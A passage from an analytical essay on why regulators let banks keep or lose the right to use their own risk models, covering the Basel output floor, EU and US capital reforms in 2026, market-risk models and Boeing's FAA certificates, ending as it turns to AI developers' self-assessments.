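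For the same reason, a government has a motive to keep permissions that it knows are flawed. If it withdraws them alone, its banks lose business to foreign ones. Withdrawing them jointly with every other country would avoid that loss, but the Basel Committee works by consensus, so a large member can delay a joint withdrawal or demand something in return for agreeing.

### Where the model misleads

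A government benefits from leniency only if the business it gains (*g*) exceeds the crisis cost at home (*h*). The crisis cost abroad (*s*) makes leniency harmful to other countries but does not affect the government's choice. If the home cost in the example were 4 instead of 1, each country would stay strict even against a lenient rival.

Rescuing banks can be very expensive for their home governments. In *Do Not Blame Basel*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Arnal and Lannoo (2026) put the fiscal cost of bank rescues after the 2008 crisis at roughly 10 to 13% of the EU's GDP. A finance minister who expects to pay for the next rescue has a selfish reason to be strict with the country's banks.

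However, the new business arrives now, while the crisis may come under another government. Ministers can therefore treat it as "some other guy's problem", in David Stockman's words. If they count only half of a home cost of 4, they compare a gain of 3 with a loss of 2 and choose leniency.

Euro-area banks have paid more than €81 billion into a common fund for dealing with failing banks, which shifts part of the cost of a failure from *h* to *s* and makes leniency more tempting. But since 2014 the ECB, not national supervisors, has decided whether the largest banks may use their own risk models. A euro-area government can no longer have its own supervisor treat a national champion's model leniently, so it has to defend the bank when the EU or the Basel Committee writes the rules.

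Countries can also agree not to undercut each other. Sweden's 25% floor on mortgage risk weights could have shifted business to foreign banks that lend in Sweden. The Finnish supervisor decided to apply the Swedish floor to banks registered in Finland, including Nordea, one of the largest lenders in Sweden (FIN-FSA, 2025). In the model, such reciprocity reduces *g* to zero.

### Germany and its smaller firms in the Basel II talks

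Germany's small and medium-sized firms, the *Mittelstand*, borrow mostly from banks, and few have a credit rating. The first draft of Basel II, in 1999, based risk weights on ratings from outside agencies. This would have suited American companies, many of which had ratings, better than German ones. Germany therefore had a reason to support internal ratings that was separate from the lobbying by large banks that Lall describes.

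The second draft, in January 2001, allowed banks to use internal ratings, but Germany disliked the resulting capital requirements. German banks often make long-term loans to smaller firms, which tend to default more often than large ones. The long terms and the higher default risk both raised the capital requirement. In late 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the draft unacceptable, and Germany threatened to oppose the EU law that would put it into effect.

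In July 2002 the Basel Committee announced a concession. For companies with yearly sales below €50 million, it reduced R, the formula's correlation with the economy:

R for a smaller company = R for a large company − 0.04 × (1 − (S − 5) / 45)

S is yearly sales in millions of euros, and the formula treats sales below €5 million as €5 million. The Committee also let banks treat business loans of less than €1 million as retail loans, which have lower weights. Supervisors could exempt loans to smaller domestic companies from the extra capital required for long-term lending.

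The table applies the formula for company loans, which resembles the retail formula but adds a factor for the length of the loan. It assumes a €2 million loan to an unrated company, a probability of default (PD) of 1%, a loss given default of 45% and a length of two and a half years:

| | Large company | Company with sales of €5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.193 | 0.153 |
| Modelled risk weight | 92% | 72% |
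| Capital at 8% | €148,000 | €116,000 |
| Standardised risk weight | 100% | 100% |

The concession made permissions more valuable. The modelled weight is 8 points below the standardised one for the large company and 28 points below it for the small one. A bank that lost its permission would therefore face a bigger increase in required capital on loans to small companies, which the German government was trying to protect.

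The Committee justified the change by arguing that large firms' fortunes follow the economy closely, while small firms more often fail for reasons of their own. That is plausible, so German pressure may have produced a correction that the formula needed anyway. Banks in every country, not only Germany, could use the lower correlation, although those that lent most to small firms gained most. The episode fits the two-country model in one respect, because the other members valued Germany's agreement enough to change the terms to get it.

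### The bargain over the output floor

By 2016 the argument was about how far models should be able to reduce capital requirements. The Basel Committee consulted on setting an output floor between 60% and 90% of the standardised total. It also proposed ending the IRB approach for loans to banks and the largest companies. Members could not agree on the floor by the end of the year, and the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee postponed their January 2017 meeting, which was due to approve the package.

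Press reports at the time gave these positions:

| Country | Position on the floor | Likely effect on its large banks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% or higher | Small, because a 2010 law already kept their requirements from falling below a standardised minimum |
| Germany | None at first, then a low one | Large for banks with low modelled weights |
| France | No higher than 70% | Large for banks with low modelled weights |

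In December 2017 they settled on 72.5%, halfway between 70% and 75%. The number looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how far models understate risk.

The difference between a 72.5% floor and a 75% floor mattered less than the length of the dispute suggests. For a bank at the floor, the higher figure would raise required capital by 3.4%. France and Germany gained more from the rest of the package, in which European governments accepted a limit on the models but kept most of them. Banks could still estimate the probability of default for other banks and the largest companies, although regulators would supply the other inputs. The floor applied to a bank's total risk-weighted assets rather than to each type of loan, so a high modelled weight in one portfolio could offset a low one in another. The floor would take years to reach its full level, and in the meantime supervisors could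 cap the resulting increase in a bank's risk-weighted assets at 25%.

The American position fits a policy of favouring national champions as well as the French one does, since a country can gain from a rule that mostly restrains its rivals. It also fits a sincere distrust of models, which was already evident in American law. The negotiating positions alone are not enough to determine which motive mattered more.

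Arnal and Lannoo describe the EU as "among those that pushed hardest" for a credible limit on internal models. This is hard to reconcile with the reported positions of its two largest members, or with the European Commission's public criticism of the draft in 2016. The description may fit some smaller members or the EU's supervisors better.

### The EU reopens the question in 2026

The floor took effect in EU law in January 2025. In March 2026 American regulators proposed a capital framework without a floor, which would also drop most banks' internal models for credit risk. Meanwhile the European Commission was consulting governments, banks and supervisors on how to make EU banks more competitive. It asked whether to change the floor's 72.5% level, and whether to extend its temporary reliefs or make them permanent.

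The French Banking Federation (FBF, 2026) asked the EU to freeze the floor at its 2026 level of 55%. For the invented bank with a standardised total of €48 billion, a 55% floor is €26.4 billion. That is below even its lower modelled total of €31.2 billion, so the frozen floor would have no effect on the bank, whereas the full floor would.

Supervisors mostly resisted. In April, the EBA told the Commission that banks' capital levels should be maintained, according to Agence Europe's *European Banking Authority sets out its priorities for strengthening competitiveness*. PYMNTS's *Banking Sector Unhappy With EU Updates to Capital Regulations* (2026) reports that in June Europe's banking regulators rejected the industry's calls for major changes.

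In its Communication of 17 July, the Commission took a position between the two. It said that deviations and delays in "some major jurisdictions" had increased concerns about EU banks' competitiveness, and noted that some countries had removed the floor altogether. It promised "clear proposals" on the floor and on its reliefs for mortgages and for companies without credit ratings, but insisted that banks' resilience must be preserved. A European Commission factsheet, *A more competitive banking sector for a stronger Europe* (2026), promises the package for the first quarter of 2027 and commits the Commission to "continuing to allow" banks to use internal models.

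In the factsheet, the Commission lists that commitment under balancing resilience with the financing of the economy, and does not mention the models' accuracy. If the right were entrenched, one would expect this kind of reason, since it concerns the harm from removing the right. But one line in a two-page summary is too little to show that the Commission would keep models it believed to be wrong.

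The American plan would give up most of the models, so the United States would have much less need of a floor, which exists to limit what models can do. Arnal and Lannoo conclude that the plan is no precedent for an EU that would keep the models and weaken the floor. If European governments only wanted to match the United States on credit risk, they could give up the models too. The French banks' proposal would instead keep the models and stop the floor from rising.

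It is also unclear whether EU banks were at a disadvantage. The ECB found that the largest EU banks would face higher requirements under the American rules in force before the 2026 proposal than under the EU's own, while medium-sized banks would face somewhat lower ones. Arnal and Lannoo advise caution because the ECB published few details of its data and method. They add that much of the capital saving attributed to the American reforms comes from changes unrelated to the floor.

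The complaint is strongest for market risk, where both sides still let banks use models and the banks compete directly in trading. The EU had twice delayed new trading rules because American and British ones were looser, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU versoepelt tijdelijk banknormen om concurrentie* (2026). On 4 June 2026 the Commission adopted a measure to soften the new rules' effect until the end of 2029, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member governments. The EU openly adjusted its rules to protect its banks from foreign competition. Arnal and Lannoo support the measure because it is narrow and temporary.

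Arnal and Lannoo are much more critical of making the floor's reliefs permanent. Most of these end in 2032, but EU law already allows an extension of up to four years. Once banks have planned around a relief for a decade, ending it looks like a new burden. Arnal and Lannoo also suspect that much of the industry's complaint is more about losing an advantage some banks had come to regard as permanent than about lending.

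### France against Finland and the Netherlands

The ACPR, the French supervisor, wants permanent changes to the EU's output floor but faces resistance from its counterparts in Finland and the Netherlands (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). The ACPR's deputy head has argued for changes on the merits, citing the repairs to banks' models.

The Dutch position is the best documented. The finance minister, Heinen (2026), in *Consultatiereactie Nederland over het concurrentievermogen van de Europese bankensector*, sent parliament a reply to the Commission that his ministry had written with De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank and supervisor. It gives these answers on the floor:

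| Proposal | Dutch answer |
|---|---|
| Prolong some or all of the temporary reliefs | Somewhat disagree |
| Make some or all of them permanent | Somewhat disagree |
| Reduce the 72.5% | Fully disagree |
| Increase the 72.5% | Fully disagree |
| Apply the floor only to a banking group as a whole | Fully agree |

The ministry and the central bank want the EU to wait for the EBA's studies of the relief measures before deciding on them. They see no uneven playing field on capital between EU banks and the largest American banks, and they regard the recent American changes mainly as a loosening of rules that were stricter than the international standard. They also warn against a "race-to-the-bottom", which is the outcome in the two-country model.

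The Dutch Banking Association (2026) told the Commission that "financial over-resilience undermines competitiveness". *Proposals by the Netherlands to simplify the banking regulatory and supervisory framework*, from the Dutch Ministry of Finance and De Nederlandsche Bank, also seeks more competitive banks, but through a more integrated EU market and simpler rules, and it does not propose lowering the floor.

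A government can therefore want strong banks without defending every capital saving they ask for. But the Netherlands may also have less at stake. According to its reply, the floor currently has a limited effect on Dutch banks because the EU has narrowed the use of models, the models have improved, and banks have adapted in advance. The one change it fully supports, applying the floor only to whole groups, would help banks with subsidiaries. The Dutch position is evidence against the simplest version of national-champion politics, in which governments always side with their banks, but not against a version in which their support depends on how much is at stake.

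### Mortgages and firms without ratings

Another explanation for Europe's attachment to models is that its banks hold different loans from American banks. American banks sell many of their mortgages to government-backed companies, and large American firms often borrow by selling bonds. European banks keep more mortgages on their own books and provide 75% of companies' debt financing, by the Commission's figures. Most of the companies they lend to have no credit rating. If these loans are safer than the standardised weights imply, a rule based on those weights will burden European banks more than American ones, and defending the models may simply be good policy.

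This argument has merit for unrated companies. Under the 2017 standard, countries that bar regulators from relying on rating agencies, such as the United States, may assign a 65% risk weight to certain sound companies with listed securities. In countries that use ratings, unrated companies normally get a 100% weight. The EU's temporary relief lowers this to 65% when a bank calculates its floor. For a bank at a 72.5% floor with a capital requirement of 11.2%, the relief reduces the capital needed for a €1 million loan from about €81,000 to about €53,000.

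But the design of this relief undermines the floor. A company qualifies only if its probability of default is no higher than 0.5%. The bank estimates that probability itself, so its model helps set the floor that is meant to constrain it. In the German data up to 2012, the models were least reliable for these borrowers. The mortgage relief is better designed in this respect because it depends partly on the losses a bank has recorded.

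The argument also wrongly implies that countries with similar lending take similar positions. Dutch banks hold large mortgage books. Finance Finland, the Finnish industry's lobby group, warns in *Basel III threatens to substantially raise banks’ capital requirements* that the rules will hit mortgages and company loans hardest and that Nordic banks have many of both. Yet the supervisors in both countries resist the relief that France wants. Finland is the weaker example because a supervisor does not speak for its government, whereas in the Netherlands the finance ministry co-wrote the reply.

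Capital rules may also hold back useful lending. FBF's *Rétablir la compétitivité bancaire pour augmenter la capacité de financement de l’UE* (2026) estimates that its proposals would free €42 billion of capital in France and make room for €496 billion of loans. That is almost €12 of lending for every €1 of capital, which assumes that banks would lend against all of the freed capital and pay none of it out to shareholders. The federation attributes €308 billion of the loans to permanent relief for mortgages, which would do little for companies. The Commission warns that more mortgage lending can push up house prices where housing is scarce.

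There is little sign so far of a shortage of bank loans. The Dutch reply cites an ECB survey in which only 7% of the firms that considered bank loans relevant to them had trouble getting one. Loans by banks in the EU and its closest neighbours grew by 21% between 2016 and mid-2025, while the EU economy grew by 25% before adjusting for inflation. Arnal and Lannoo report that the euro area's central banks told the Commission they had no evidence that capital requirements hampered banks' capacity to lend. But the floor had barely begun to apply in this period, so these figures do not measure the effect it will have at 72.5%.

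If the standardised weights are too high for safe borrowers, the direct remedy is to lower them for every bank. Banks without internal models would then benefit too, and a bank that lost its permission would face a smaller jump in required capital. The European Banking Federation has asked for the reliefs to become part of the standardised approach, and the Commission has promised to assess whether unrated companies should need an outside rating. If the proposals due in early 2027 lower the weights for all banks, that would suggest the EU is correcting an overestimate of the risk in European lending. Permanent reliefs that apply only when calculating the floor would instead reward the banks that hold permissions and make those permissions harder to end.

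## Cases in which permissions were withdrawn or handed back

Regulators have withdrawn some self-assessment rights, and banks have handed back others. These exceptions are a way to test the four explanations for why most permissions last. If the capital cliff protects permissions, they should end where losing them would raise required capital least. If past spending protects them, permissions for cheap models should end before those for expensive ones. If supervisors depend on banks' expertise, permissions should end where supervisors can measure the risk themselves. If governments are shielding their banks from foreign rivals, they should let permissions end only for models that matter little to that competition.

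### Operational-risk models

Basel II let banks model operational risk, such as losses from fraud or lawsuits. A bank had to estimate the yearly loss it would exceed only once in a thousand years, usually from a few years of its own records and some from other banks.

Such records can leave estimates of rare losses very imprecise, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose the chance of a loss more than *x* times some base amount is 1 / *x*^*a*. The loss with a one-in-a-thousand chance is then 1,000^(1/*a*) times the base amount, which is 100 times if *a* is 1.5 and 316 times if *a* is 1.2. With twenty large losses on record, the usual estimate of *a* has a standard error of about 0.3. A bank could therefore defend either value, although 1.2 requires about three times as much capital as 1.5.

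The Basel Committee proposed ending the use of banks' internal models for operational risk in March 2016 and did so in its December 2017 reforms. The Committee gave two reasons in its summary of the reforms: some banks had lost more than their operational risk capital could cover, and losses from misconduct and weak controls had proved hard to model.

The replacement uses a bank's accounts to calculate a "business indicator", the sum of its income from interest, fees and trading. The capital charge is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that, so a bank with an indicator of €5 billion needs €720 million. The international standard then adjusts the charge for the bank's own losses over the past ten years, but countries may skip that step. According to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the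 board*, the American version simply multiplies the charge by 12.5 to get risk-weighted assets, which would be €9 billion for this bank.

The change would reduce the requirement for the largest American banks. According to figures from American regulators, reproduced by the law firm Debevoise (2026), nine banks had $1,745 billion of risk-weighted assets under operational-risk models and would have $927 billion under the new method. These banks therefore had no reason to fear that losing the models would sharply raise their capital requirements. Banks elsewhere had often adopted the models by choice, so more of them probably saved capital by using them.

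Supervisors could apply the replacement without the banks' modelling skill, because its inputs come mostly from published accounts. It could therefore serve as a fallback standard, a method that applies as soon as a regulator stops accepting a firm's own assessment. It is not obviously more accurate. Travis Hill, who chairs the FDIC, the American agency that insures bank deposits, had misgivings about applying a precise official weight to a risk so hard to quantify. The Committee could justify the change without settling whether the replacement was more accurate, because a crude rule at least treats banks alike.

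### Shareholdings and loans to large companies

The 2017 reforms also stopped banks from modelling the risk of their shareholdings. Most holdings now get a fixed risk weight of 250%, and speculative holdings in unlisted companies get 400%. The simplest option under the old IRB rules had used 300% for listed shares and 400% for others, so some banks were no worse off. The Committee gave banks whose own models had produced lower weights five years to adjust to the higher ones.

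For loans to large companies, the Committee withdrew only part of the right. If a company has yearly sales above €500 million, a bank may still estimate its probability of default (PD), but not the loss given default (LGD). The rules set LGD at 40% for an ordinary unsecured loan. The same applies to loans to banks and other financial institutions, except that the LGD is 45%.

The risk weight is proportional to LGD, so this change alone would raise the weight on a large company by a third if the bank had estimated its LGD at 30%. But the same reforms dropped the 1.06 multiplier on all IRB weights, which reduced the rise to 26%. The officials who oversee the Committee had promised in January 2016 not to raise overall capital requirements significantly, so the reforms had to offset increases like this one with reductions elsewhere.

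The capital cliff can explain this pattern, since the Committee kept banks' models for mortgages, where they save the most capital, and delayed and softened the changes to company loans. But the quality of the data explains it just as well. Banks see thousands of mortgage defaults and very few by large companies, so a regulator who cared only about accuracy would have allowed models for much the same loans.

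The reforms are better evidence on whether past spending protects a permission. Banks had built expensive systems for estimating LGD and modelling operational risk, but this did not protect either kind of model. The spending may have helped banks keep their PD estimates, although the Committee's willingness to discard the other models suggests that it cared more about data than about what banks had spent.

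### The Collins Amendment

The United States offers a better test, because a law there had removed most of the benefit banks got from their credit models while leaving the models in place. Section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, known as the Collins Amendment, makes the capital requirements for banks in general a minimum for the largest ones.

The largest banks therefore calculate their capital ratios with both the standardised approach and their own models, and must meet the stricter result. The Basel output floor is 72.5% of the standardised total, while the American floor is in effect 100%. The hypothetical bank whose total the Basel floor set at €34.8 billion would have to use its full standardised total of €48 billion under the American floor.

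The regulators' estimates for the nine banks, as of June 2025, show what was left of the benefit:

| Risk-weighted assets ($ billion) | Standardised approach | Banks' models | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 7,235 | 4,890 | 6,165 |
| Operational risk | none | 1,745 | 927 |
| Falling credit quality of derivatives partners | none | 280 | 207 |
| Market risk | 453 | 453 | 546 |
| Total | 7,673 | 7,362 | 7,820 |

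(The totals differ slightly from the sums of the rows.)

The models reduced risk-weighted assets for credit by 32%, as large a reduction as many European banks get. But the modelled calculation also includes operational risk and the risk on derivatives, which the standardised calculation excludes. These additions offset most of this reduction, so the modelled total was only 4% lower than the standardised one.

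Even that 4% was mostly unavailable to the banks. The extra capital that banks must hold to pass the Federal Reserve's stress tests counts only in the standardised calculation. Including such buffers, the nine banks needed $764 billion of CET1 under their models and $858 billion under the standardised approach. Each bank had to meet whichever requirement was higher, so together they needed $860 billion. If all nine had lost their permissions, they would have needed about $2 billion less.

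The rules required these banks to run the second calculation whether or not it helped them, so the models had become more a duty than a right. Abolishing the calculation would save them staff and paperwork. The American case is therefore good evidence that regulators can end models nobody is defending, but weak evidence about what happens when banks resist.

### Tarullo's proposal and the twelve years after it

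Daniel Tarullo, then the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank regulation, proposed dropping the IRB approach in a speech in Chicago in May 2014. He had three main objections:

- The models were so complex and opaque that banks could manipulate them or make mistakes, and supervisors would struggle to notice.
- Investors learned little from them about a bank's true condition.
- They relied on short runs of past data, so requirements would fall in good times, rise in bad ones and underrate rare disasters.

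He also argued that the United States could do without them. The Collins Amendment set a floor, the leverage ratio was a second backstop, and the stress tests provided a forward-looking measure of risk. In those tests, the Federal Reserve uses its own models and loan data it collects from banks to estimate their losses in a hypothetical recession. It still depends on banks for records, but much less for modelling skill, and it doesn't have to accept a bank's own loss estimate.

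His first three objections could also be made in Europe, where supervisors heard the same complaints about the same kind of model but chose to inspect and repair. Withdrawal would have cost American banks almost nothing, while European banks would have faced the jumps in required capital described earlier. This resembles the comparison of Small Bank and Big Bank, in which similar models are treated differently because revoking one would cost less. It isn't a clean experiment, because American banks sell many of their mortgages and American regulators had stress tests of their own design well before 2014. But it is the strongest evidence among these cases that the cost of exit matters.

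The American case also poses a problem for the theory. If the cliff were the main obstacle, regulators should have ended the models soon after Tarullo's speech. They did not formally propose doing so until July 2023, and the rule was still unfinished in early December 2026. The right saved its holders almost nothing, and a senior regulator had publicly called it unnecessary, yet it lasted at least twelve more years. The Basel negotiations, which ended only in December 2017, account for some of the delay. Low stakes may account for more, because optimistic models did little harm with the Collins floor in force and regulators had no urgent reason to remove them.

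### The failed proposal of 2023

The 2023 proposal would have ended banks' use of their own models for credit and operational risk. Large banks would still have calculated their capital requirements twice, but the second calculation would have used a new set of official risk weights instead of their models. The proposal failed mainly because it would also have raised capital requirements.

| Proposal | Estimated change in required CET1 capital | Outcome |
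|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | +16% for the bank holding companies affected | Rescinded in March 2026 |
| September 2024 outline | +9% for the eight largest banks | Never formally issued |
| March 2026 | +1.4% for nine banks, or −4.8% with related changes | Final vote due in December 2026 |

EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) is the source of the figures for the first two proposals. The figures cover different groups of banks, so they are only roughly comparable. All three proposals would clearly have ended the use of banks' own credit models, and they differed most in how much capital they would have required.

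Debevoise attributes the 2023 plan's failure to public backlash and dissent among regulators. The plan went beyond the Basel standard in several places, adding 20 percentage points to the risk weights on mortgages and 10 to those on other retail loans. It would also have forced banks well below the top tier to run a new set of calculations. Pension funds and other businesses outside banking objected to a rule that gave sound borrowers the lower risk weight only if they were companies with listed securities. None of these complaints depended on how accurate banks' models were.

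The banks did not oppose the 2026 version of the rule, which they would have done if they had been trying to keep the models themselves. Regulators could end the models once they stopped using the same rule to raise capital requirements sharply.

### The proposal of March 2026

The new proposal would again end banks' use of their own models for credit and operational risk. In the memo *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff argue that the model-based calculation has added complexity "without commensurate benefits". They expect the replacement to be simpler and more consistent across banks, and the stress tests to make up for some of the lost sensitivity to risk.

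The staff's estimates of the effect on the nine banks' required CET1 capital are:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| New risk weights, without credit and operational-risk models | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge on the eight most important banks | −3.8% |
| Stress tests: smaller losses on trading and operational risk | −4.3% |
| Stress tests: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

The first line is an average across the nine banks. Debevoise reports a standard deviation of 8.7%, so some banks face much higher requirements and others much lower ones. The total may also be out of date, because the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised its stress-test changes on 30 September, after the staff made these estimates.

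The governors disagreed far more about the capital cuts than about the models. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Lisa Cook welcomed a smaller role for banks' credit models. Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 effort, dissented from the whole package because he thought the cuts "unnecessary and unwise", but he did not defend the models. He wanted the largest banks to keep calculating the existing standardised figure as well as the new one, partly to be sure of complying with the Collins Amendment.

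Michelle Bowman, the governor now in charge of bank regulation, made the argument most relevant to national-champion politics. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026) argues that ending credit models is the proposal's biggest departure from the Basel standard and "results in higher capital charges for U.S. banks" than for foreign ones. She supported it anyway. On its face, the U.S. government is giving up an advantage that its rivals keep.

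The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because American banks could not use that advantage while the Collins Amendment was in force, and the rest of the package cuts their requirements. A government that wants to lower its banks' total capital requirement has no particular reason to defend the models if it can lower the total by other means. But a government that wanted the lowest possible requirement would have asked Congress to repeal the Collins Amendment instead, because banks would have needed $764 billion of CET1 under their models alone, against $818 billion under the combined proposals. American regulators did not do so, which counts against the strongest version of the theory.

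On 1 December 2026 Bowman testified that the Federal Reserve expected to finalise the rules shortly. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Fed's board is due to vote on them on 10 December.

### Banks' own ratings return in a smaller role

The American proposal would still leave some room for banks' own judgement. A loan to a company would normally get a risk weight of 100%, but the weight would drop to 65% if the bank's own rating system classed the company as investment grade, meaning very likely to repay.

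The conditions resemble those for an IRB permission. The bank must use the ratings in its business decisions, update them at least once a year and have them independently validated each year, with a comparison against outside information. Debevoise sees this as a way for banks to reuse rating systems they built for the old models.

The new role gives banks less room to understate risk. Under the IRB approach, every small reduction in a borrower's PD saves a little capital. Under the new rule, a bank gains only by moving a borrower across a single threshold. Banks are most tempted to overrate companies just below that threshold, and supervisors know to look there. Still, the bank's assessment would again decide how much capital many loans need. Regulators expect risk-weighted assets for company lending to fall by 18% under the proposal as a whole.

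American regulators may not use outside agencies' ratings, so for most companies they have no source of ratings other than the banks. This is the clearest sign in the American case that regulators rely on banks' expertise. They could end the use of banks' models because the stress tests gave them their own estimate of total losses, but they still needed the banks to judge which companies were sound.

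### Why market-risk models survived in the United States

The reform would keep market-risk models. The table of risk-weighted assets above gives the same market-risk figure, $453 billion, under both current methods because American rules have no separate standardised method for market risk. Regulators would have had to create a replacement before revoking these models.

*Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks, describes the proposal's new standardised method as "a credible fallback approach". Aiken and colleagues defend keeping banks' own models alongside it because the models capture risk more accurately when the data are good and give banks more credit for positions that offset each other.

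This is arguably justified on merit, because a trading desk learns every day whether its losses exceeded the model's prediction. If that should happen on 1% of days, it will happen two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days, and a supervisor will soon notice a model for which it happens fifteen times. She would need decades to gather comparable evidence on loans to large companies.

Barr objects that the proposal would cap the charge for market risk at the standardised figure, even when a bank's model gives a higher one. Suppose the standardised charge is always 100, while the model gives 70 in a calm year and 130 in a turbulent one. The model averages 100 over the two years, but the cap reduces 130 to 100, so the bank's charge averages 85. A model that is right on average would then produce too little capital, and permission to use it could never raise the bank's requirement.

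He also criticised the absence of an output floor. That matters less, because the Basel floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, and market risk is only 7% of the nine banks' total. With everything else standardised, a 72.5% floor would affect them as a group only if the standardised figure for market risk were more than six times the modelled one. A smaller multiple would be enough for a bank that mostly trades.

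The staff replied that trading as a whole would need more capital. They estimated that requirements for market risk alone would fall by about 6%, but that the total including derivatives and related operational risk would rise from $224 billion to $242 billion. Both sides' figures can be right. Either way, regulators kept the only class of model that would still save the banks capital and ended the others.

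### Banks that handed back market-risk models

Outside the United States, some banks have chosen to give up market-risk models under trading rules that the Basel Committee agreed in 2016 and revised in 2019. The rules now require approval for each trading desk instead of for a bank's trading as a whole. Each desk must regularly pass two tests, one comparing the model's predictions with actual losses and the other checking that the model tracks the desk's real profits. A desk that fails badly must move to the standardised method, without a long dispute over a plan to return to compliance.

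The bank also needs enough real market prices for each factor in the model, such as an interest rate or a share price. It usually needs at least 24 observations a year, spread out over time. A factor with too few gets a separate and usually higher capital charge.

A desk's model is therefore worth keeping only if it saves the bank more than it costs to run. Suppose the standardised method would require €50 million of capital and the model €40 million, and that capital costs the bank five percentage points a year more than debt. The model saves €500,000 a year. If data, staff and testing for that desk cost €2 million a year, the bank should hand the permission back, because it would need a capital saving of €40 million to break even.

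Many banks seem to have made this calculation. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body for derivatives dealers, has warned that few banks plan to use the new models. In the United States, Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* advises firms to weigh the costs and benefits of seeking approval desk by desk. Banks can easily forgo approval because they have to calculate capital under the standardised method for all their desks anyway.

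Some of these banks had run market-risk models since the 1990s, so they had spent as much on them as any bank. That does not seem to have stopped them from giving the models up when the yearly cost exceeded the yearly saving. European banks had done the same with credit models for small portfolios.

Banks gave up these permissions voluntarily, so the cases provide less evidence about how supervisors treat an unwilling bank. The automatic rule for failing desks is more useful. It removes the supervisor's discretion and keeps each loss of permission small, so a failing desk costs the bank some capital without endangering it. But some regulators have softened the terms so that more banks will keep their models. Barr complains that the American proposal reduces the penalty for risk factors with too few prices, and the EU has eased its version until 2029.

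### Boeing's airworthiness certificates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, took back a right it had granted to Boeing, a national champion. Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had long let Boeing's own employees inspect finished aircraft and issue these certificates on its behalf.

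Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation authorities around the world grounded the model, with China and the EU acting before the United States. In November 2019 the FAA announced that its own inspectors would issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX aircraft until it was confident in Boeing's quality control. In 2022 it did the same for the larger 787, which had production faults.

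The FAA gave part of this authority back almost six years after the first withdrawal. In September 2025, it announced that Boeing and the FAA would issue certificates for the two models in alternating weeks. The FAA said that it had reviewed Boeing's production quality, and that the change would give its inspectors more time to watch the production line. The ECB gave a similar reason for relying more on banks' own checks of their models.

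Boeing is one of America's largest exporters, and it can sell an airliner abroad only if foreign regulators trust the FAA's certificate. After the groundings, an FAA that looked too close to Boeing had therefore become a commercial problem for the company. A government that wants to help a national champion would usually be expected to protect its privileges, but it can also take away the company's right to assess itself if customers no longer believe the assessment.

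The withdrawal was also narrow, covering only the final inspection of each aircraft, which FAA inspectors already knew how to do. Boeing's employees continued to approve much of the detailed design work on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA would have needed far more engineers to replace them.

The FAA's own checks did not catch every defect either. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The FAA itself had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate a few months earlier. A final inspection cannot easily find bolts missing behind a finished wall, whoever carries it out.

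### The cases compared

| Case | Capital cliff or equivalent | Money already spent | Reliance on the firm's expertise | Defence of national firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational-risk models, 2017 | None for the largest American banks, mixed elsewhere | High, but did not prevent withdrawal | Low, since the replacement uses company accounts | Little visible |
| Shareholdings and large companies, 2017 | Real, but phased in and partly offset | High, but did not prevent partial withdrawal | Lower, since regulators now set LGD | Helped keep banks' PD estimates |
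| American credit models, 2026 proposal | None on average | High, with some systems reused | Reduced by stress tests, but ratings still needed | Overall capital requirements fall |
| Market-risk models handed back | Small for the desks concerned | High, but did not prevent surrender | Not tested, since banks chose to leave | Some countries eased the rules to keep models |
| Boeing's certificates, 2019 | Slower deliveries, but sales could continue | Little at stake | Low for final inspections | Strong, but foreign distrust worked against it |

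In most of the five cases, firms gained little from the permission. Only the change for large companies clearly took something valuable from unwilling banks, and there regulators withdrew half the right and gave back some of the capital. All five cases had a ready fallback. Boeing's case followed a public failure and the 2017 reforms followed a financial crisis, but most credit models stayed in place after that crisis. A public failure may help start a withdrawal but not be enough to complete it.

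The cases in the table support the capital cliff explanation most and the past spending explanation least. Reliance on expertise fits the details well, because regulators tended to stop where they could no longer do the work themselves. National-champion politics is harder to judge, because the American government lowered its banks' capital requirements in another way, and a show of independence may have served Boeing's interests.

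These five cases are weak evidence. Four of them grew out of the same Basel reforms, so they are not independent, and the list includes only cases in which a right ended or shrank. If half of all self-assessment rights are worth little to their holders, and the five cases amount to two independent episodes, there is a one-in-four chance that both episodes would involve such rights by chance alone.

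Evidence is missing on rights that could have been ended with little loss and had a fallback, but survived anyway. American banks' right to use their own credit models was one from 2014 until at least 2026. If there are many others, a small private gain and a ready fallback make withdrawal possible but not likely.

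## What legal standing AI developers' own risk assessments have

AI developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities and write their own rules about what to do with the results, and several laws now require them to do both. So far these laws give a developer's conclusions much less weight than bank regulators give a bank's estimates, so developers have few self-assessment rights that could become entrenched. One European procedure and a bill that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, circulated in the US Congress come closer to the treatment banks get.

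### One evaluation and one framework

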